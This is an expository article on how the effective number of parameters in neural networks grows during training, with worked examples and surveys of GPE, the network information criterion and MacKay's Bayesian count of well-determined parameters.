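Proofs of early alignment mostly concern networks with one hidden layer, and many need strong assumptions about the data. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) proves under much weaker assumptions that a wide ReLU network ends up acting like a narrow one. *Compressive Sensing* describes the theory for networks with more hidden layers as largely open.

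Xu and colleagues trained a network with 32 image filters to recognise handwritten digits, starting from extremely small weights. By the time it classified every training image correctly, the filters had clustered around two opposite directions, and its test accuracy was 97.6%. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the filters formed clear groups in the last convolutional layer and much weaker ones in the first.

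*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weight matrices of language models with small starting weights also collapse into low-dimensional structures first and expand later.

### Learning in jumps

If the units form groups early and new groups appear later, the network should gain complexity in steps. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, so training slows down near it and speeds up as the weights move away in one of those directions.

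According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), a network with very small starting weights begins near a saddle where all weights are zero. It stays there for a while, then escapes, and the loss drops suddenly. If the resulting network is too simple to fit the data, training approaches another saddle at a lower loss and escapes again with a slightly more complex network.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues study networks with no nonlinear activation functions, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. They conjecture that training visits a series of saddle points whose matrices have increasing rank. They prove this only for the path between the first two saddles and support the rest with experiments. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies an even simpler model, in which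 the training loss falls in steps.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that the pattern holds throughout training in ordinary networks, especially those with several hidden layers.

Duplicated units explain why a wide network stalls at the zero-gradient points of narrower networks. Splitting one hidden unit of a narrow network into two, each with the original input weights and with output weights that add up to the original output weight, gives a wider network that computes the same function. If the narrow network's gradient is zero, so is the wider network's. Xu and colleagues call this the embedding principle, which states that the loss surface of a wide network contains every zero-gradient point of every narrower network.

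In an experiment with 50 runs at each width, networks of different widths stalled at similar loss values, but the wider ones were more likely to go on to lower losses. Splitting a unit never reduces the number of directions in which the loss has negative curvature and can increase it, so a point where a narrow network gets stuck may only slow a wide one.

### When units do not cluster early

Hidden units become duplicates early in training mainly when the starting weights are small. If the starting weights are large, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the units keep their random directions and the network behaves almost like a linear model with a fixed Jacobian. Xu and colleagues describe a theorem for one hidden layer of ReLU units as the width tends to infinity. Above a threshold starting scale, the relative change in the input weights during training tends to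 zero. Below it, the relative change grows without bound if the two layers also meet a balance condition.

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares three training runs on four data points:

| Starting weights | Weight decay | Speed of fitting | Groups of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Fast | None |
| Large | λ = 0.001 | Fast, within a few hundred updates | Two main groups, formed much later |
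| Small | None | Slower | Two main groups |

With large starting weights and weight decay, duplicate hidden units appear at the end of training. Likewise, in experiments by Doimo and colleagues, duplicates formed only with weight decay and only after the training error had reached zero. A network's effective size can therefore fall during training as duplicates form.

Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, also produces groups of similar units. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the remaining units have to compensate for those that are off, which favours units that do similar jobs. Dropout does this without small starting weights, and it reached a low loss faster in their comparison.

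Some problems are hard to learn unless the units differ from the start. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) defines a layer's effective width as the number of independent directions needed to approximate the activity of all its units to a given accuracy. Near-duplicate units therefore add almost nothing to it. The paper's main example has D inputs, each 1 or −1, and a target equal to the product of k of them. If you know which k inputs matter, a tanh network whose width is proportional to k can compute the product.

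To find those inputs by following noisy gradients, the network needs an initial effective width that grows roughly as D^(k−1)τ², where D is the number of inputs and τ is the size of the error in the gradients. This effective width ignores the signs of the input weights. With k = 3 and τ fixed, doubling D quadruples the width needed. A wide layer full of duplicates would learn such a target no more easily than a narrow one, unless its gradients were very precise.

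The bound applies to an idealised learner that cannot move its input weights when the gradient signal is zero. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the hidden layer's complexity rose and then fell, which again differs from the steady growth that Xu and colleagues describe.

### Effective size as a function of training time

For a linear model you can calculate the effective size exactly at every step. Start from zero weights and apply gradient descent with step size η to half the sum of squared errors. In the direction with eigenvalue μᵢ, each step removes a fraction ημᵢ of the remaining error. After t steps, the model has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ημᵢ)ᵗ of whatever the targets contain in that direction, noise included. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions:

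p_eff(t) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ημᵢ)ᵗ]

This is the right number for the penalty because optimism, the amount by which training error is lower than test error, depends on how much each fitted value responds to the noise in its own observation. Optimism equals 2/n times the expected inner product of the noise and the fitted values. That expected inner product is σ² times the sum above, so the penalty is 2σ²p_eff(t)/n.

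For the four-weight network with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0, treated as linear, a step size of 0.005 gives:

| Steps | μ = 100 | μ = 10 | μ = 1 | μ = 0 | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.99 |

The effective parameter count approaches 3 but never reaches 4, because moving along the redundant direction doesn't change the outputs, so the gradient along it is always zero. Of the other three directions, the strongest is half fitted after one step, the next after about 14, and the weakest after about 138. A penalty based on the raw count would be 8σ²/n at every step, while the correct penalty is 2.9σ²/n after 10 steps and 6σ²/n after 1,000.

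*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) uses the continuous-time version of this formula and calls the directions with zero eigenvalues a frozen subspace. Weights there never change during training, which is a reason to start with small ones. Among the other directions, those with the smallest eigenvalues harm generalization most, because noise moves the weights furthest there, but they are also the slowest to learn. If a network has a fixed random first layer and more hidden units than training examples, widening it adds only frozen directions, so the functions it can learn become no more complex.

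The formula is exact only while the Jacobian stays fixed, which is roughly true of wide networks with large starting weights. When the starting weights are small, the eigenvalues change during training. The 61-weight network begins with about 11 sizeable eigenvalues and gains more as its hidden units become nonlinear and diverge from one another. These new eigenvalues add to the growth in effective size that the formula describes for fixed eigenvalues.

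### Counting hidden units by principal components

In the early 1990s, researchers began to measure effective size during training from the activity of the hidden units. They recorded each hidden unit's value on every training example, then used principal component analysis to find the independent directions in which these values vary, in order of importance. If 10 hidden units vary almost entirely in 3 directions, the layer has about 3 effective hidden units. In the network with 10 inputs, 3 units correspond to 37 weights.

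Andreas Weigend and David Rumelhart used a closely related method in 1991. According to *Estimating the Number of Hidden Neurons of the MLP* (Santos, Barreto and Medeiros, 2010), they compared the effective rank of the hidden units' activity with that of the hidden layer's weights. The two ranks became equal as the network converged, which suggested when to stop training.

According to *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000), the experiment in *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (Weigend, 1993) showed that networks trained by gradient descent learn a problem's eigenvectors in sequence, starting with the first. The linear formula above gives the same order.

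David Opitz turned the idea into a complexity penalty in *Analyzing the structure of a neural network using principal component analysis* (1997). Opitz argued that existing penalties ignore how weights interact, although the effective number of parameters often differs dramatically from the total. The new penalty used principal components to detect hidden units with overlapping functions, and Opitz reported much more accurate complexity estimates than standard methods gave. *The Effective Size of a Neural Network*, published the same year, also took a principal component approach.

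Santos and colleagues used such a count to test how many units fully trained networks could lose. They counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance, then trained a new network with that many hidden units. A network that classified spinal conditions shrank from 24 units to 4, or from 243 weights to 43, and its test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 86.4%. For a breast cancer data set, 50 units became 3 and accuracy rose from 95.4% to 95.9%. On an artificial data set, 10 units became 3 and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.9%.

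The 95% threshold is arbitrary, and a component that varies little can still matter if its output weights are large. The count can also miss the redundancy at the start of training. Five nearly linear tanh units with different random weights have values that vary in 5 independent directions, so the method would find 5 effective units, even though the network's output is nearly a single linear function with 11 coefficients.

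### Large networks that resemble smaller ones

Caruana and colleagues compared the functions that networks compute rather than their hidden units. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on NETtalk, a standard task in pronouncing English text, and saved each one at its lowest test error. They then trained a network with 800 hidden units and, after every pass through the data, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network.

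As it trained, the 800-unit network came closest first to the best 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit one, then to the 50-unit one, and so on. The squared difference between these models was about 200 to 400, while their error on the true answers was about 1,600, so they were much closer to each other than to the correct function.

Caruana and colleagues attribute the sequence to the starting weights, because a network that starts with small weights needs many updates to develop large ones and so learns simple functions first. They did not estimate an effective number of parameters, so the comparison shows only that the large network's function went through similar stages.

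As a result, extra units did little harm. Across seven problems, with 100 to 1,000 training points and up to 800 hidden units, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three, and the difference was small. Conjugate gradient is a faster training method than gradient descent because it takes larger steps in better-chosen directions. On a simple curve-fitting problem, it reached a lower training error than gradient descent but overfitted significantly more.

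### Early stopping

Early stopping means measuring the error on a held-out validation set during training and keeping the weights from the point where that error was lowest. This selects a network with a smaller effective size without removing any weights. In the four-weight example, stopping after 100 steps gives 2.39 effective parameters, and stopping after 10 gives 1.45.

Stopping early helps when the true function has only small components in the weak directions. Fitting a direction completely adds σ² of noise to the summed squared error of the predictions, and ignoring it adds the square of the true function's component in that direction. In the example, stopping before fitting the direction with eigenvalue 1 reduces the error if the true function's squared component in that direction is well below σ².

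In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) tested the effect of surplus units by training networks with one input and two hidden units on 100 noisy examples. When the true function needed both hidden units, test error did not rise meaningfully late in training. When the true function was zero everywhere, so that both units were surplus, test error reached a clear minimum partway through training and then rose. Fukumizu proved that, in networks with linear units and plenty of data, this happens because the parameters that fit only noise are smaller in mid-training than at the end.

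### A charge that is too heavy at first

A penalty that adds a fixed amount per weight does not account for this growth. While the 5 hidden units are copies of one another, it counts 61 weights when 13 would be enough, and while they are all nearly linear, 11 would be enough. Using such a penalty early in training to choose a network's size would remove units that were redundant only because they had not separated yet.

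Weight decay has a related problem, although it penalizes the size of weights rather than their number. In the small-weight equations above, adding weight decay reduces the growth rate of the aligned units from |a| to |a| − λ. If λ is larger than |a|, the weights shrink to zero and the network never learns anything beyond a constant. If λ is smaller, the weights grow, but slowly, and the network may never learn a weaker feature that it would otherwise have learned later. It would therefore make sense to leave weight decay off until the units have separated.

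Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann (1992), in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, compared two schedules for weight decay. They trained networks with 10 tanh units on artificial data from several kinds of function, applying weight decay either throughout training or only after the validation error began to rise. They generated six data sets for each kind of data and ranked 16 methods, with 1 as the best rank. Methods whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank.

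| Method | Average rank, no noise | Average rank, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay switched on after overtraining began | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Constant weight decay | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Early stopping, smaller steps after overtraining began | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Early stopping, constant step size | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Trained to convergence with no precautions | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Delayed weight decay had the best average of all 16 methods on noise-free data, and on noisy data it was just behind a pruning method that averaged 2.1. Constant weight decay did worse on noise-free data than taking no precautions. Results varied a lot between datasets, however, and constant decay ranked 1st, 2nd, 7th, 8th and 11th on the five kinds of noise-free data. A different penalty on large weights, devised by Weigend and Rumelhart, also did better when delayed, averaging 2.0 compared with 5.6 when constant.

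These results are consistent with a penalty that is too heavy while the hidden units are still duplicates, but this explanation is an inference because Finnoff and colleagues did not measure effective size. The choice of λ could also explain part of the gap. Finnoff and colleagues used fixed training parameters for all their experiments, and a λ that suits a network close to its solution may be too strong for one that has barely started training.

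The noise-free results also show a limit of the penalty 2σ²p_eff/n. When σ² = 0, the penalty is zero whatever the effective size, yet the networks still overfitted. Finnoff and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that overfitting means fitting noise. A network trained on too few examples can also make errors on inputs between them, and a penalty proportional to the noise variance cannot correct for those errors.

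## Generalized Prediction Error step by step

Generalized Prediction Error (GPE) is the classical penalty with an effective number, p_eff, calculated from the trained network in place of p:

GPE = training error + 2σ²p_eff/n

Moody introduced the Generalized Prediction Error in 1991 and published the theory behind it in 1992. The theory describes a network trained to a minimum of its objective, with or without weight decay. It therefore applies at the end of training, not early on, when many hidden units are still copies of one another.

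### Noise as a small disturbance

The derivation compares the trained network with one trained on the same inputs but with noise-free targets. Noise in the targets shifts the weights slightly from the noise-free solution, and p_eff measures how much the outputs shift as a result. Moody states the result and only sketches the calculation, but for squared error with weight decay it takes a few lines.

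Let b be the vector of errors that the network still makes when trained on noise-free targets, with one entry per training example. This is its bias. Adding a small noise vector ε to the targets shifts the minimum of the objective. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, which determines how far the weights move, to first order:

change in weights = A⁻¹Jᵀε, where A = JᵀJ − Σᵢ bᵢSᵢ + λI

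Sᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights, so it describes how the output curves as the weights change. A is half the Hessian of the training objective. Jᵀε is the pull of the noise on each weight. Multiplying it by A⁻¹ gives the resulting change in the weights, which is large in directions where the objective curves little and small where it curves sharply.

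Multiplying the movement by J gives the change in the outputs, which is Cε, with

C = JA⁻¹Jᵀ

C is the generalised influence matrix. It is an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the output on example i when target j rises by one unit. In linear regression without weight decay, C is the projection H from the classical derivation.

Curvature adds a smaller, second-order change to the outputs, q. The training errors are therefore b + (I − C)ε − q. On fresh targets at the same inputs, with new noise ε′, the errors are b + ε′ − Cε − q. Now square both, add them up over the examples, average over the noise and drop everything beyond second order. With q̄ for the average of q, this gives

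n × expected training error = |b|² − 2b·q̄ + σ²(n − 2 tr C + tr C²)

n × expected test error = |b|² − 2b·q̄ + σ²(n + tr C²)

The terms in |b|² and q̄ are the same in both errors, so they cancel and leave a difference of 2σ² tr C. Dividing by n gives the penalty 2σ²p_eff/n, where p_eff = tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries of the influence matrix. Each diagonal entry is the response of one fitted value to its own target. The argument depends on the variance of the noise but not on the shape of its distribution.

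Moody writes the same matrix as C = ½TU⁻¹Tᵀ, which also covers other measures of error. U is the Hessian of the training objective. T has a row for each example and a column for each weight. Each entry is the mixed second derivative of the summed training error with respect to that example's target and that weight. For squared error, T is −2J. If the noise variance differs between examples, σ² becomes a weighted average of the variances, in which examples with more influence on the fit count more.

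### How one weight can count as two

The curvature term Σ bᵢSᵢ contains the bias, so it vanishes if the network can reproduce the true function exactly. A model with a single weight w that outputs cos w and sin w on its two training examples shows the term's effect. As w changes, this pair of outputs moves around a circle of radius 1, and training without weight decay finds the point on the circle nearest to the targets.

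Suppose the noise-free targets lie at distance d from the centre of the circle. Then JᵀJ = 1 and A = d, so p_eff = 1/d. If the targets lie on the circle, d = 1 and the weight counts as one parameter, even though the model is curved. If they lie halfway to the centre, the same small noise moves the nearest point on the circle twice as far, and the weight counts as two parameters. If they lie at distance 2, it counts as half a parameter. The effective number of parameters can therefore exceed the number of weights, but only when the model is both curved and biased.

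### The linearised count

Without the curvature term, A is JᵀJ + λI, and the trace becomes a sum over the eigenvalues of JᵀJ:

p_eff = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)

A direction counts as almost a full parameter when its eigenvalue is much larger than λ, as half a parameter when the two are equal, and as almost none when its eigenvalue is much smaller. For the network with four weights and eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0, λ = 1 gives 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0 = 2.40 effective parameters instead of 4. With n = 50 and σ² = 1, the penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.096.

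| λ | μ = 100 | μ = 10 | μ = 1 | μ = 0 | p_eff | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.90 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.024 |

Weight decay of λ = 1 gives a total close to the 2.39 from stopping gradient descent after 100 steps. Compared with early stopping, weight decay shrinks the middle direction more and the weak one less.

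An exactly redundant direction has eigenvalue 0 and adds nothing to the penalty at any positive λ. If all 5 hidden units in the 61-weight network were copies of one another, the linearised count would be at most 13, so with n = 100 and σ² = 1 the penalty would be at most 0.26 instead of 1.22.

Without weight decay, the term for a redundant direction is 0/0. JᵀJ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, so A has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Two ways around this are to leave out the zero directions or to let λ shrink towards zero. In the four-weight example, both give 3, the rank of J.

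### The experiment with three sigmoids

Moody tested the theory on a problem where the effective number could be measured directly. The data came from a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves) plus noise from a uniform distribution, with 50 examples in each training set. The model was also a sum of three sigmoids, trained with weight decay of various strengths. Moody averaged the training and test errors over 10 training sets and worked backwards to the number of parameters that would explain the gap:

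implied p_eff = n × (test error − training error)/(2σ²)

The full formula, with the curvature term, matched the implied number to within experimental error. The linearised formula matched it only for very large λ.

The match at large λ makes sense because λI then dominates A and the curvature term has little effect. At smaller λ, weight decay still biases the model by pulling the weights away from their true values. The curvature term can also be large compared with the smallest eigenvalues, which are probably close to zero in a sum of three similar curves. This would explain why the linearised count failed even though the model had the right form.

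The experiment used only 10 training sets of 50 examples, so random variation in the training noise alone gives the implied number of parameters a standard error of about one, unless Moody corrected for it. The experiment also tested a model that could represent the true function, whereas the theory's main advantage over the classical penalty is for models that can't.

### Choosing an architecture

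To choose a network, you estimate the prediction risk of each candidate and keep the one with the lowest estimate. Trying every candidate is impossible even for small networks. Moody calculates that a network with 10 inputs and 12 hidden units has 145 weights. Each weight can be present or absent, which gives about 4.5 × 10⁴³ possible networks.

Moody's alternative grows a network by adding a few hidden units at a time. Training first adjusts only the new units, then all the weights together. The search selects the network size with the lowest estimated risk, then prunes inputs and weights from that network. Pruning continues past the first rise in estimated risk, because the estimate can fall again as more weights are removed.

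Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, used this search to choose a network that predicts the credit ratings of 196 firms from 10 financial ratios. They estimated the risk by five-fold cross-validation and by multiplying the training error by 1 + 2p/n. Here p was the raw parameter count, so this was not a test of p_eff. Among networks with 2 to 11 hidden units, both estimates were lowest at 3. Pruning then cut the network from 37 weights to 27, and the cross-validation error fell from 1.81 to 1.70 steps on the rating scale.

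The formula and cross-validation agreed on the best network size but not on the error. With the reported training error of 1.32 steps, the formula gives the 37-weight network a prediction error of 1.55 steps, well below the 1.81 from cross-validation. A smaller effective number of parameters would have lowered the estimate further. So either the raw weight count was not too high here, or other problems with the formula outweighed the overcount. Each cross-validation network also trained on a fifth less data, which explains part of the difference.

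### The link with cross-validation

GPE approximates leave-one-out cross-validation. For a model that is linear in its weights, leaving out example i and retraining changes the error on that example from r to r/(1 − Cᵢᵢ), where Cᵢᵢ is the example's diagonal entry in the influence matrix. If Cᵢᵢ is small, the squared error grows by a factor of about 1 + 2Cᵢᵢ. The average squared leave-one-out error is therefore the training error plus roughly 2σ²p_eff/n.

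According to Moody, Liu in 1993 and Moody both showed that the general form of GPE also agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation for nonlinear models, up to terms smaller than 1/n. GPE replaces the n extra rounds of training with one matrix inversion. The approximation is good when each example has little influence on its own fitted value, and it breaks down as Cᵢᵢ approaches 1.

### Noise, cost and local minima

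GPE's penalty is proportional to σ², so an estimate that is half the true value halves the penalty. The usual estimate is the sum of squared training errors divided by n − p_eff. It has the same weakness as Sarle's versions of FPE and AIC, because overfitting can look like low noise. It is safer to estimate σ² once, for example from repeated measurements, and use that value for every candidate.

The Hessian takes little computation for small networks and a great deal for large ones. It has 3,721 entries for 61 weights, but with p weights the number of entries grows as p² and the work of inverting it as p³. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe a faster estimate for networks with one hidden layer, which uses only the second derivative of the training error with respect to each individual weight. Other researchers used this estimate to decide when to stop pruning.

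This shortcut doesn't account for redundancy. Suppose two duplicate tanh units have output weights with identical columns in J, each with a sum of squares of 10. The eigenvalues for this pair of weights are 20 and 0, so with λ = 1 the pair counts as 20/21, or 0.95, parameters. If you treat the weights separately, each counts as 10/11, for a total of 1.82. The shortcut still lowers the count for weak weights, but it counts duplicates almost twice.

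The derivation also assumes that noise moves the weights only slightly, so that they stay near one minimum. Moody's answer, as for cross-validation, is that the estimate concerns the particular network you have. That is reasonable for a single training run, but Moody also recommends restarting from several random sets of weights to find a good minimum. Choosing the best of many runs lowers the training error, and p_eff does not account for this.

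### New inputs

MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, objects that GPE is "not always a good predictor of generalisation" because its derivation assumes that the network is tested only at the training inputs. A very flexible network can do well at those inputs and badly between them, so the assumption fails for models with too many parameters. MacKay gives no figures for this. The paper also identifies p_eff with the Bayesian count γ, which is correct for the linearised version.

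GPE can underestimate the error at new inputs, as a linear model with 40 parameters and 50 examples shows. The expected training error is 0.2σ², and GPE adds 1.6σ². The total, 1.8σ², is exactly the expected error for new targets at the training inputs. If the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the expected error at new inputs is 5.4σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation gives about 5σ² if all the examples have equal influence, so it accounts for most of the difference. With 4 parameters, the expected errors at the training inputs and at new inputs are nearly equal, at 1.08σ² and 1.09σ².

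Moody's assumption was common. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) notes that statistical work on smoothing has mostly measured error at the training inputs. The paper defines an effective number of parameters for any set of inputs.

Mao and Jain (1997), in *A note on the effective number of parameters in nonlinear learning systems*, extended Moody's framework by adding noise to the test inputs as well as to the targets. They showed that this widens the gap between test and training error and raises the effective number of parameters, and checked the result with Monte Carlo experiments. A likely reason is that a small shift in input changes the output of a steep function a lot, so input noise harms networks with large weights more. In their experiments, weight decay improved the networks' performance on new data.

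### The network information criterion

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, derived a related penalty without assuming that test inputs repeat the training inputs. It works for any smooth loss function, including those for classification, which MacKay had listed as a gap in GPE. The criterion, NIC, is

NIC = training loss + tr(GQ⁻¹)/n

Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training examples. G is the covariance of the loss gradient across those examples. If the gradients vary widely, a different sample of data would have produced different weights, and if Q is small in some direction, the weights move far in that direction.

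The weights that minimise the training loss differ from the best possible weights by a random amount with covariance Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/n. *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, by Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, shows that this makes the expected loss on new data tr(GQ⁻¹)/(2n) higher than that of the best possible weights. It lowers the expected training loss by the same amount, so the expected gap between the two losses is tr(GQ⁻¹)/n. Gradient descent that picks examples at random with a constant step size also leaves the weights fluctuating around the minimum, but this raises both losses equally and doesn't change the gap.

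If the model can represent the true distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, G equals Q, so the trace is p and NIC becomes AIC. With additive noise, NIC's penalty reduces to Moody's.

MacKay's objection is weaker for NIC when n is large, because the theory covers new inputs from the same distribution. It still matters when p is close to n, because NIC ignores terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and those terms are no longer small.

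Murata and colleagues point out that models should be compared this way only when one contains the other, a restriction that also applies to AIC and GPE. The training loss on any one data set differs from its average by a random amount of order 1/√n, which is much larger than a penalty of order 1/n. With 100 examples, these are roughly 0.1 and 0.01. When one model contains the other, as with networks that have 3 and 4 hidden units of the same type, both share the random part, so it cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel between a tanh network and a network built from radial basis functions. Moody's method of growing a network step by step meets the restriction because each network contains the previous one.

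Hagiwara and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that when two hidden units have the same input weights, or an output weight is zero, Q has no inverse and NIC is undefined. Murata and colleagues replied that they expected the effective number of parameters to exist as a limit when the weights approach such a point, but gave no proof.

The example with two tanh units shows why the count needs weight decay to discount nearly redundant weights. With input weights of 0.9 and 1.1 and no weight decay, each direction counts as μ/μ = 1, so the linearised count is 4. It stays at 4 however close the two units get, and drops to 2 only when they are identical. With λ = 0.01, the count at 0.9 and 1.1 is already about 2.1, and it changes smoothly as the units merge.

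### Tests on deep networks

The statistician Kei Takeuchi had published the NIC formula in 1976, and recent work usually calls it Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC). Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, knew of no earlier test of it on deep networks. They trained five small models, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, on three image datasets. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels to calculate the matrices exactly.

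TIC tracked the gap between test and training loss closely, much better than the Hessian alone. A separate experiment on 2,000 images of house numbers varied the number of hidden units and the share of random labels. TIC again matched the gap more closely than a penalty based on the parameter count.

These results support the theory more than they support TIC as a practical tool, because Thomas and colleagues calculated the matrices from test data. They also ignored the small eigenvalues of the Hessian, since most of them were close to zero. In a network that fits the training data perfectly, every example's gradient is close to zero, so calculating G from that data would make G and the penalty almost vanish, though the gap may be large. Some of the correlation probably comes from dividing by n, since the training sets ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 images.

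Thomas and colleagues also tried replacing tr(GQ⁻¹) with the ratio of two traces, which needs no inverse. The ratio worked best for large gaps and overestimated small ones. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) criticises this shortcut. The matrices have a few large eigenvalues, which reflect the differences between classes, and many small ones. With few classes, the small eigenvalues dominate both traces, so the ratio doesn't reflect how well the network separates the classes.

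In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with more than 5,000 networks of 12 designs on four data sets. They argue that TIC's assumptions hold in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the Jacobian stays almost fixed during training, as is typical of very wide networks. Outside this regime, networks learn new features, their Hessians have redundant directions and the theory no longer applies.

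The results mostly followed this division. When the weights far outnumbered the examples, TIC correlated well with the gap, though less strongly for convolutional networks than for linear ones. In small networks with far fewer weights than examples, the correlation was usually weak or absent, and for one three-layer network it was negative even with exactly calculated matrices. However, the correlation was strong in small networks without activation functions, which had only 0.02 weights per example.

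This test was stricter than the 2019 one in one respect, because Naganuma and colleagues calculated each correlation among networks of the same design trained on the same data, so differences in training set size could not produce it. However, they estimated the penalty from validation data, so they did not predict the gap from the training set alone. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, two common training techniques that could move networks away from the NTK regime.

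An exact Hessian for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need more than 200 terabytes of memory, so Naganuma and colleagues approximated further for the larger networks, including one with about 134 million weights. They used only the diagonal entries of the matrices, or the ratio of traces. In the small networks, the diagonal version was 50 times faster than the exact calculation. Because a diagonal version counts duplicated weights separately, its value is not a reliable effective number of parameters. It can still be useful for ranking networks, and the correlations measured how well it ranks them.

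Naganuma and colleagues used it that way in a single search, on one data set, for good training settings for ResNet-8. The search dropped unpromising settings early, based on either TIC or validation loss. With TIC it kept the settings that turned out best, and with validation loss it ended up with the third best.

Naganuma and colleagues also describe a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, which compared more than 40 measures across 10,000 training configurations. No measure predicted generalisation in every setting. Information criteria often had almost no predictive power when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the case their theory covers, but could be highly predictive when the distribution changed.

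## The Bayesian count of parameters determined by the data

Generalized Prediction Error estimates a trained network's error on new targets. Bayesian model comparison calculates how probable the observed data are under a model as a whole, without choosing particular weights. The two methods give almost the same count of parameters but different penalties. MacKay explained the Bayesian method, which Stephen Gull and John Skilling had developed for reconstructing images, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992).

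A Bayesian model has a prior, a probability distribution that states which weights are plausible before the data arrive. It also has a likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data for any particular weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights once you have seen the data:

posterior = likelihood × prior / evidence

The evidence is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It doesn't affect which weights are most probable, so you can ignore it when fitting a single model. But if you are comparing two models that seemed equally plausible before you saw the data, the ratio of their evidence gives the odds between them afterwards.

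The evidence penalises flexibility without an added penalty term. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one. A flexible model spreads them over many data sets, so each gets less than it would from a simpler model. If both models fit the observed data equally well, the simpler one usually has the higher evidence.

### The Occam factor for one weight

Suppose a model has one weight, and the prior spreads it evenly between −5 and 5. The data then narrow the plausible values to a range 0.1 wide. Only about a hundredth of the prior's values fit the data well, so averaging over the prior multiplies the best likelihood by about 0.01. This multiplier is the Occam factor:

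evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

MacKay describes such a model as a collection of submodels, here about 100, only one of which remains once the data are seen. The factor of about 1/100 subtracts 4.6 on the log scale, so the weight is worth adding only if it raises the best log-likelihood by more than 4.6, whereas AIC requires a rise of only 1.

The penalty for a parameter that the data constrain grows with the number of examples, n. The posterior width is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve the width and add ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the penalty. This is the source of the ½ log n per parameter in BIC, which leaves out the width of the prior. A weight that the data do not constrain has a posterior as wide as its prior, so its Occam factor is 1 and it adds no penalty.

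### Many weights and the definition of γ

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ_w², the most probable weights minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights, with λ = σ²/σ_w². For a given noise variance, stronger weight decay therefore corresponds to a prior that favours smaller weights.

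MacKay approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with widths that come from the Hessian. In the linearised version, the posterior variance in direction i is σ²/(μᵢ + λ), and the prior variance is σ²/λ. The ratio of the two is λ/(μᵢ + λ), the share of the original uncertainty that remains. The number of parameters determined by the data, γ, adds up the shares that the data have removed:

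γ = Σᵢ [1 − λ/(μᵢ + λ)] = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)

A term is close to 1 if the data fix the weights in that direction and 0 if only the prior does. In the network with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0, λ = 1 gives the following:

| Eigenvalue | Posterior variance / prior variance | Term in γ | Log cost of the narrowing, ½ log(1 + μᵢ/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
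| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.40 | 3.85 |

The redundant direction adds nothing to either total.

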